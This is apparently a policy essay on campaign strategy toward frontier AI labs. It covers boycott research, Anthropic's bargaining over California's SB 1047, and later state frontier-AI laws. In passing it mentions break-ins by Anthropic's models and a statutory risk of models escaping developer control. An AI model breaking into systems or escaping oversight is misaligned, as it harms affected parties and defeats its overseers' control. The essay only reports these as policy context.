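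Brangus makes a good argument for judging acts separately. It doesn't make sense to trust or distrust a company as large as Anthropic as a whole, because its leaders disagree, its departments have different incentives, and some of its people will make sacrifices on principle while others break promises.

The best case for sparing Anthropic rests more on what would happen if the company were weaker than on incentives. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance. Frontier labs can do some useful things that few others can, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing convincing evidence of it, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do them. He feels worse when he imagines today's industry without it. If he's right, a campaign that damaged only Anthropic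 could leave everyone less safe.

Carlsmith has joined Anthropic, and he admits that the job may distort his views and lend the company more credibility than he intends. Yet he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with present knowledge. So even a sympathetic insider gives campaigners no reason to exempt Anthropic from a binding rule.

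### Leverage over a lab with a reputation

*The MisAnthropic Statement* singled out Anthropic in November 2026. Campaigners who take this approach can argue that Anthropic is the lab most likely to give in to pressure. It uses its reputation for safety to attract customers and recruits, so it has more to lose than a company without that reputation. Many of its employees also joined because they shared the campaigners' fears.

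Activists in other fields have long targeted companies with good reputations. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) used data on corporate boycotts and found that firms with better reputations were more likely to become targets. According to Sharon Gilad's 2013 Jotwell review of an earlier version, they also counted each firm's announcements about social responsibility in the six months before a boycott, and firms that made more of them were more likely to be targeted. King and McDonnell argue that a company that claims to be virtuous creates expectations that make its lapses more noticeable, and that a famous target brings activists more attention.

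Both reasons apply to Anthropic. However, the study is about which firms activists choose, and they could be choosing badly. Gilad worries that responsible firms are pressed to improve further while irresponsible ones escape pressure. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists most often target the companies that have given way most readily in the past and those that have resisted hardest. A movement that followed this pattern might put most of its effort into Anthropic and xAI and neglect Google, which has far more money than either.

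There is some evidence that attacks on a company's reputation work. According to the Kellogg School of Management, Brayden King examined 133 boycotts of 177 firms between 1990 and 2005, all reported in at least one of five national newspapers. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott lasted. On Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 0.5% would be roughly $7.5 billion. This is not a forecast, because the 0.5% is an average for boycotts that made the news, and investors in 2026 may care little about criticism they have heard before. Anthropic had no public share price for a campaign to affect until it listed in November.

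Media coverage seems to matter more to a boycott's success than lost sales. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that coverage best predicts whether a boycott will succeed, and that the most successful boycotts typically get it by targeting a single well-known company. His paper *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* also reports that boycotts had more influence on firms whose sales or reputation had recently declined. By that measure, the months after Anthropic abandoned its pledge and disclosed the break-ins by its models were a promising time to pressure the company.

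However, a company under pressure may not do what the campaign wanted. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) compared 221 boycotted firms with 221 similar firms that had not been boycotted. It counted "prosocial claims", meaning press releases about a firm's good works. After a boycott, the targeted firms issued about 58% more of these than expected from the comparison firms' record, and each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate by another 12%. The new claims were no more likely than the old ones to involve giving money away. The firms were publicizing their good works without necessarily making any concessions.

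In the study, firms with high reputations generally responded more than others, but among firms that had already made the most prosocial claims, the most admired were the least likely to issue a burst of new ones. McDonnell and King think such firms feel protected by the image they have built. A lab such as Anthropic, which has spent years explaining how much it cares about safety, might react in the same way and assume that the criticism will pass. The study measured press releases, so it doesn't show whether these firms were also slower to change what they did. Still, a campaign shouldn't assume that a lab will give way quickly to protect a valuable reputation.

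The argument about staff is mixed too. Carlsmith says he might leave if he came to think his job was a mistake, and that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Employees who think this way are worth talking to. Brangus is less hopeful, because employees hold shares worth millions of dollars, have close friends at the company and, in Brangus's impression, meet disapproval if they strongly criticize it in the open. Attacking all employees could easily strengthen those loyalties. A precise complaint gives worried employees something to raise with their managers.

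Elmore's own objection also applies, in reverse, to singling out. If a campaign brought down Anthropic alone, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would remain, and they would have learned to avoid making safety claims. In the invented example, a lab that faces an unconditional attack loses 8 units because it presents itself as careful. If campaigners ignore labs that don't present themselves this way, the simplest way for the lab to regain the 8 units is to stop doing so.

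### What different groups can do together

Groups in a movement don't have to take the same stance. PauseAI could oppose every lab while Encode works with some of them on a bill. PauseAI's opposition may help Encode by making it look reasonable, or hurt it by discrediting both groups. Sociologists call this influence of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderates the radical flank effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a group with either moderate or radical aims and either moderate or radical tactics, and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. Average support for the second group was higher when the first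 group's tactics were radical than when they were moderate, at 5.25 compared with 5.01 in the animal rights experiment and 73.2 compared with 69.3 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Each difference is small, about 0.14 standard deviations.

In the experiments, radical aims made no reliable difference to support for the moderate group. A demand to halt all frontier AI is a radical aim, even if a group pursues it through peaceful marches. The experiments give little reason to think that such a group makes a transparency bill's sponsors look more reasonable, though they don't suggest that it harms them either. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the radical tactics in the animal rights experiment, where activists blocked entrances to offices. But those activists also threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and some advocated violence, so the result doesn't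 show what effect a peaceful blockade would have.

In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group itself averaged 2.99 when it used radical tactics, compared with 3.94 when it used moderate ones. The researchers found no loss of support for the wider cause in either experiment. But the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments by Willer and two colleagues in which extreme protests made people identify less with the causes behind them. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with 485 and 455 participants, on protests about university catering and fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in one experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the other.

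Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. In politics, opponents of a bill will try to persuade people that the groups are really the same. The experiments also varied the activists and not the company they opposed, so they offer some evidence on dividing work between groups but no direct evidence on whether to spare Anthropic.

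Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, come much closer to that question. They built a mathematical model of two activists and two firms, then had people play the parts in an online experiment about internet privacy. One firm regulated itself with a basic privacy policy, while the other had no policy and maximised profit. A cooperative activist could endorse one of the firms, which protected it from attack by a confrontational activist. The firms competed for the endorsement by offering stronger privacy rules, and the loser had to make concessions equal to the harm the confrontational activist threatened.

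The firms offered the cooperative activist more when the threatened harm was greater. People playing donors noticed this and moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one. This supports the idea that hostile groups can help groups that negotiate. But both activists favoured the self-regulating firm, and it offered less than its rival. A firm that expects gentle treatment has less need to offer much in return, and a safety-focused lab that can count on campaigners' goodwill may also offer less.

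The game gave activists much more power than they have in politics. The confrontational activist could always force the loser to concede, whereas no AI safety group can force Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything without a government's help. A legislative group's endorsement wouldn't stop PauseAI from protesting, either. Grandy and Hiatt (2024), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, note that few studies have examined how activists' simultaneous use of different tactics affects firms. The experiment's lesson about favouritism is therefore best treated as a warning, although it is consistent with the payoff example.

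### When each stance is the better choice

Grading is the best general policy for watchdogs and most legislative groups. It works when a campaign wants specific, feasible actions from labs, such as publishing test results or supporting a bill, and can check whether labs take them. The campaign must also be willing to lower a lab's grade sharply when the lab breaks its word. A campaign that can't check labs' conduct or won't punish reversals will end up rewarding good public relations.

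Blanket opposition suits a group that wants to halt frontier AI altogether. Such a group objects to what all the labs do, so differences in how carefully they do it matter less, and praising one lab may confuse the group's supporters. Blanket opposition is also reasonable where outsiders cannot verify any lab's promises. Its drawback is that the group cannot reward a lab for behaving better, which is tolerable if other groups are grading labs at the same time.

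A campaign has good reason to single out one lab when it has a specific demand that the lab could meet without waiting for its rivals, and when it will say publicly what would end the attack. For example, it could ask Anthropic to let its embedded evaluators publish their findings. A demand that Anthropic shut down would not qualify, because the company can gain nothing by complying. Campaigners should also intend to make the same demand of OpenAI or Google next, or the other labs will learn that it is safer to promise nothing.

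Exempting some labs is the hardest stance to justify as a policy. A campaign about one product, such as a chatbot that produces abusive images, has no need to mention labs whose products don't do that, and a group with a small budget can't pursue every lab at once. But a campaign can choose its targets for these reasons without promising any lab that it won't be targeted later. Such a promise would give the lab less reason to keep up the conduct that earned it the exemption.

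## Bargaining with a lab over a bill: Anthropic and SB 1047

A legislative group that judges labs on each action will eventually deal with a lab that offers to support its bill in return for changes, as Anthropic did with California's SB 1047. Anthropic listed the changes it wanted in July 2024, lawmakers accepted some of them in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Anthropic's letters and the bill's successive versions are public, so anyone can check what each side gained.

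### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of CAIS. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) recorded in June.

Anthropic was responding to the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by retraining one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage,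 from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision.

The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which was a safety framework with legal force. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the company had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028, the company also needed a yearly outside audit.

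A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the protocols, issue guidance and update the computing threshold. The Attorney General could sue over any violation, even one that had harmed nobody. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

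### Anthropic's demands and the August text

On 23 July Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, declining to support the bill as it stood and listing the changes that would win its support. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. It said its own leaders had spent months writing the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities during the first product launch under it. It argued that an agency that had never built a frontier model might well enforce the wrong things.

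Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would design and publish its own protocol. Before a catastrophe, the state would act only if the company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A developer could therefore share liability for an attack someone else carried out with its model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help plan an attack, whereas a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one.

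The argument about inexperience is good, but deterrence has a weakness the letter doesn't address. Anthropic expected its plan to appeal to sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. The company responsible might be unable to pay for the damage, and a lab that doubts the danger is least likely to take precautions unless a rule requires them.

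Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, when the committee passed the bill. The table compares them with Anthropic's demands. It draws on Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a co-sponsor's account, with further details from the California Legislature's final text, which includes a few changes made a week later.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the August text did | Met? |
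|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm only for a missing, unpublished or ignored protocol, false statements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, but let courts order compliance earlier | Partly |
| No Frontier Model Division; an existing agency could only raise the threshold | Abolished the division, but gave the Government Operations Agency its work on thresholds, guidance and auditors; enlarged the supervising board from five to nine | Partly |
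| Protocol quality as a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and made protocol quality a factor | Yes |
| No uniform price lists for models and computing | Removed them | Yes |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept the checks | No |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol | Still protected reports about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
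| No whistleblower duties for contractors | Let contractors use the developer's reporting channel, but still barred them from silencing staff | Partly |
| Less exact and repeatable testing plans | Required repeatable records of tests before release instead of before training | Partly |
| No obstacle to outside testing | Exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation | Yes |
| No perjury penalty | Removed it | Yes |
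| Military and intelligence work outside "critical harm", and no catch-all category | Kept the catch-all; waived duties that strictly conflicted with a federal contract | Partly |
| A public, redacted protocol | Required one, and gave the Attorney General access to the full version | Yes |
| Duties for those who retrain a model only above $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is greater | Set the limit at $10 million, alongside the computing threshold | Partly |
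| Secure storage instead of deletion of a dangerous model | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but did not mention secure storage | Partly |
| 15 days to report an incident | Kept 72 hours | No |

Anthropic won five of its demands in full and seven in part, but did not win the other three. Its failed request on whistleblower protections is the hardest to defend. Lawmakers had widened these protections in June, soon after a letter from workers at Google and OpenAI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Anthropic feared that broad protections would encourage leaks of trade secrets, but it had used secret agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it.

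The amendments also made parts of the bill stricter. They brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026, made the state's rules for auditors binding, and made court orders easier to seek. The July text allowed court orders only against a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August text dropped that condition and relied on ordinary California law, which Calvin says lets a court act against conduct that threatens irreparable injury.

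Suppose a lab spent $200 million on computing, skipped the required tests and released a model that did no harm. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have asked for a fine of up to $20 million. Under the August text, he could have asked a court to order the tests, but he could not have fined the lab unless the release created an imminent risk. A lab that expected to avoid an accident therefore had much less to lose by skipping the tests. Anthropic had accepted enforcement before any harm occurred against a company that ignored its own protocol, so the sponsors may have conceded more on fines than Anthropic asked for.

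### Support without an endorsement

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Dario Amodei described the new text as halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had suggested, and "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that "we are not certain of this", and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

This broke no promise, because in July Anthropic had committed to supporting the bill only if lawmakers made all its proposed amendments. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result. When Wiener announced the changes, the company said only that it would review the new wording, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The sponsors had given up the July text before they knew whether Anthropic would support the amended bill.

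The letter still contained useful material for them. Amodei said the bill would put a manageable burden on companies like his, largely exempt smaller ones, and stop labs from misleading the public about their safety practices. He doubted that Congress would act in time. He also argued that transparency alone was too weak, because companies could disclose poor precautions and face only public disapproval.

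But he also gave Newsom reasons for doubt. He thought the state might misuse its power over audits, and he called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders "still a vector for overreach". He listed the three demands that had failed and blamed some of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who he thought had paid too little attention to needless burdens until late in the process.

### The other labs

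OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China, and that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That's close to fair, since Kwon objected to a state attorney general and a state board overseeing protections against weapons of mass destruction but hardly discussed how those protections would work. OpenAI's complaint was that California was making the law, so no redrafting could have satisfied it.

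Google and Meta had taken positions before the August amendments. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an Assembly committee listed Google as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill, and Meta as having "concerns". Local News Matters reported that Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that Meta said it would deter innovation. Meta worried most about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

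Of the four companies, Anthropic made the most definite offer and ended up closest to supporting the bill. Elon Musk of xAI, some lab employees and the actors' union backed it.

The amendments did little to satisfy the bill's other opponents. On 23 August, a business coalition complained in a letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024) that the amendments failed to address "the vast majority of the bill's core concerns". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called for a veto. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill was now clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

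### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to Tech Policy Press. The Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate had approved a tougher version by a much larger margin, so the concessions evidently won no extra votes there, although they may have prevented further losses as opposition grew.

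Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their cost and computing power instead of the risk they posed. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to a large model even when the model performed basic tasks. He wanted rules that were informed by empirical study of how AI systems were developing and that could keep up with them.

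In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California should act before a catastrophe and should have "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. Wiener thought the message contradicted itself by suggesting that the bill went both too far and not far enough. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, objected to regulating uses instead of development. He argued that if developers are allowed to build dangerous systems, the state has no way to enforce limits on what users do with them, let alone on the systems themselves.

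Newsom didn't mention Anthropic or any other lab, and his stated reasons had little to do with the bargain. Anthropic had asked for changes to penalties, agencies and paperwork but was content with a law that covered only very expensive models, so meeting all its demands would not have removed Newsom's first objection. Senator Scott Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office.

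### Whether the bargain was worth it

The sponsors' most useful gain was a frontier lab's written statement that it could comply with the bill. When OpenAI and Google predicted that the law would damage California's AI industry, supporters could answer that a direct competitor disagreed. The new text was also easier to follow in places. Recording a model's tests before release makes sense because a developer may not know before training which tests it will need. Courts already apply the "reasonable care" standard in most negligence cases.

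This standard is familiar, but a developer may already owe reasonable care under existing law. "Reasonable assurance" would have required the company to show that its precautions were likely to work, while "reasonable care" requires it to behave sensibly. This change and the removal of most fines before harm were the biggest concessions. In exchange, Anthropic wrote a letter that neither endorsed the bill nor asked the governor to sign it.

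There is little evidence that Anthropic's hedging caused the veto. Newsom was also hearing from OpenAI, business groups and members of Congress from his own party, including Nancy Pelosi. A firm endorsement from Anthropic would have given him more political cover if he wanted to sign, but he might still have vetoed the bill.

ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that some industry experts thought amendments made at the direction of tech companies had weakened the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, who opposed the bill, called the changes "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. CAIS has since made a similar accusation about Anthropic's lobbying.

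The accusation is partly right. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement before harm occurs and narrower whistleblower protection, and the August text made much of the first change. But it made these requests in a formal letter that explained its reasons, and others wanted some of the same changes. Calvin, who worked for the CAIS Action Fund, said that the removal of price lists was due to start-ups as well as larger companies, and that the amendments as a whole came from talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic helped to weaken the bill's penalties, but saying that it gutted the bill or caused its defeat would be an overstatement.

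The sponsors defended the result. Calvin argued that the narrower penalties still protected the public. After the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry", and none of the sponsors' statements criticised Anthropic by name. Wiener counted it as a success that the bill had "forced" the major labs to specify what protections they could offer. That was true of Anthropic, whose letters gave campaigners a detailed public position to hold it to in later negotiations.

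### What to settle before accepting a lab's amendments

- Would the campaign want this change if the lab offered nothing for it? Moving the test records to the release date probably improved SB 1047 and needed no payment. Giving up fines before harm was a real sacrifice, and the sponsors could have kept it back until they had a firm offer.
- Has the lab promised its support in writing, and for which changes? Anthropic's all-or-nothing offer left it free to decide later what half its list was worth. A campaign should ask the lab to rank its demands and name the smallest set that would secure its support.
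- What will the lab actually do? "Support" could mean a private word with an official, public testimony or a letter asking the governor to sign. The two sides should agree on the action, the date and, if possible, the wording of the letter.
- Can the exchange happen at the same time? A lab can reasonably refuse to endorse a text it hasn't read. The campaign can show it the exact wording in private and ask it to announce its support on the day lawmakers adopt the change.
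- Does the person with the final say want the same things as the lab? A campaign may not be able to get a governor to negotiate, but it should try to learn his objections before it spends its concessions on a company.
- Could the campaign live with the weaker text if the lab stayed neutral or the bill failed? Concessions can outlast a bill. When Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version that gave companies 15 days to report an incident, the same period Anthropic had asked for and failed to get the year before.

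## Writing a lab's existing practices into law

A campaign can avoid some of the bargaining that weakened SB 1047 by proposing a bill that requires what the more careful labs already do. The bill's sponsors read the safety frameworks and model reports that labs publish and pick out the practices that several labs share. They require those practices of every large developer and add what a company can't supply by itself, such as fines and mandatory accident reports to the state. If the industry complains that these practices are unworkable, the sponsors can point to the labs that already follow them.

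Campaigners don't have to like or trust a lab to want its practices written into law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is evidence that a company can publish such a policy and stay in business, however well or badly campaigners think Anthropic has followed it.

### California's SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener used this method in 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored his new bill, this time with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers found that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public.

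The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

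| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Lab practice before the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had frameworks |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must also summarise their risk assessments | At or before release | Anthropic published detailed "system cards" |
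| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models in use inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | New as a duty to the state |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New as a duty to the state |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times | New as a specific legal duty |
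| Let staff who work on these risks report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers; large ones need an anonymous channel | Monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel | Mixed; Anthropic had used secret agreements that silenced departing staff |

The first two duties match lab practice most closely. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. It named its rivals' frameworks as well as its own.

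SB 53's penalties resemble the scheme Anthropic proposed for SB 1047. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. But the bill doesn't tell courts to weigh the quality of a company's protocol after a catastrophe, so it is weaker on that point than Anthropic's proposal from a year earlier.

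The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A lab that saved $5 million by skipping promised tests would still be $4 million better off after paying the maximum fine for one violation. SB 1047's July 2024 text would have allowed fines many times larger. Bad publicity and the chance of fines for several violations at once may deter a lab more than a single fine.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were tougher. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public reports on internally used models with confidential summaries. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the Assembly amended it on 5 September. It therefore endorsed a weaker bill than the sponsors had first wanted, though the timing doesn't show that it asked for the cuts.

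Anthropic encouraged California to pass the bill, giving its sponsors the plain endorsement that SB 1047 never had. But it thought the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted later laws to require more detail from developers about their tests and to let regulators update the rules. In 2024 it had asked for an agency that could only raise the threshold, so its position had moved towards stronger regulation.

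The Senate approved SB 53's final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047's. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but he signed the milder SB 53. He did so on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). He had convened the working group whose advice SB 53 followed, and that may have mattered more to him than Anthropic's support.

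### Which developers SB 53 covers

A company's duties depend on how much computing it uses to train a model and on its revenue. It is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates, including companies under common control, together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

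The start-up in the table is invented. The other two rows assume that xAI and Anthropic have each trained a model above the computing threshold, and that Anthropic's own revenue exceeds $500 million.

| Developer | Computing test | Revenue test | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 8 × 10^25 operations, $40 million revenue | Below | Below | Nothing |
| The same start-up after 3 × 10^25 more operations of reinforcement learning, making 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Below | It must publish a basic report on the model, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but needs no framework |
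| xAI | Above | Above, counting affiliates | It must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine it if it doesn't |
| Anthropic | Above | Above | Breaking its own published framework becomes illegal |

The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General couldn't use this law to fine the start-up in the second row for failing to meet its duties, though its employees could still sue over retaliation. A start-up that used 3 × 10^25 operations to adapt somebody else's giant model would probably stay outside the law, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold.

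xAI couldn't escape the revenue test by reporting modest sales of its own. Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, which takes in billions of dollars a year, and the law adds the revenue of companies under common control. This is where a floor should have the most effect, because xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's latest index and could otherwise promise as little as it liked.

Writing Anthropic's existing practices into law changes its paperwork less than it changes the consequences of failing to follow them. Anthropic once missed a testing deadline by three days. If its legal framework contained that deadline, missing it again could be a violation, although the fine depends on severity and would presumably be small.

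### New York and Illinois

New York lawmakers had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that they amend it, Davis Polk explains. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The amendment replaced much of the bill with California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so New York's match lab practice as closely as California's do. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final act left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections. According to JD Supra, the agreed changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first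 violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

New York still went beyond existing practice in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and large ones pay towards the cost of oversight. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules. This may be the most valuable difference, because a regulator can raise the minimum requirements without waiting for another bill.

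Anthropic's role in New York's RAISE Act is harder to assess than its endorsement of SB 53. Jack Clark had warned that the act put smaller companies at risk, but Vox credits Anthropic with helping to write the law. A campaign shouldn't treat Clark's warning or Vox's account as Anthropic's formal position on the final text.

Another danger of this method, which the amendment shows, is that a minimum standard set in one state can help limit what another state requires. After California enacted its standard, New York's easiest course was to adopt the same one, and the state gave up stronger provisions that its lawmakers had already passed.

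Illinois's SB 315 adopts the existing minimum requirements and adds to them. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Springfield Business Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill in the legislature.

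The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's rules on frameworks and transparency reports almost word for word. Its main addition is a yearly outside audit. The auditor must have access to people with expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. The lab may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the lab has substantially complied with the law, where the lab departed from it, and how well the lab's internal controls work. Within 30 days, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

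The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't start until 2028. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some merit, but the auditor's main job is to compare what a lab did with what the law and the lab's own framework required, which is a narrower task than judging whether the lab is safe. A lab with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every year.

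### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts lawmakers tried to close that gap. Their proposal was part of a large economic development bill, and at first it went little further than California's law. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes a requirement for safety frameworks and a commission that would consider whether to require outside auditors. On 23 July 2026 the Senate passed the bill with much stronger provisions. Senator Rush's amendment, published as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), required three kinds of scrutiny:

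- Large developers would publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion.
- An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had complied with the law's other transparency rules, much as in Illinois.
- An independent evaluator would assess the models themselves at least every 120 days.

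The risk reports look much like the ones Anthropic already publishes under its RSP. The evaluations go well beyond that practice, because the RSP calls for outside review only in some circumstances.

Evaluators would get access to a lab's most capable models and unredacted documents, and the lab would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research, say whether they disagreed with the lab's report, and publish their findings themselves. A Massachusetts evaluator could report that a lab's models were dangerous even if an Illinois auditor had found that the lab followed its rules.

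Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Safety groups also supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). In August, OpenAI wrote to lawmakers asking them to copy Illinois instead, and it later said it wanted independent assessments to be a federal matter (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*). OpenAI had supported the Illinois law and was now using it to argue against the stronger Massachusetts bill.

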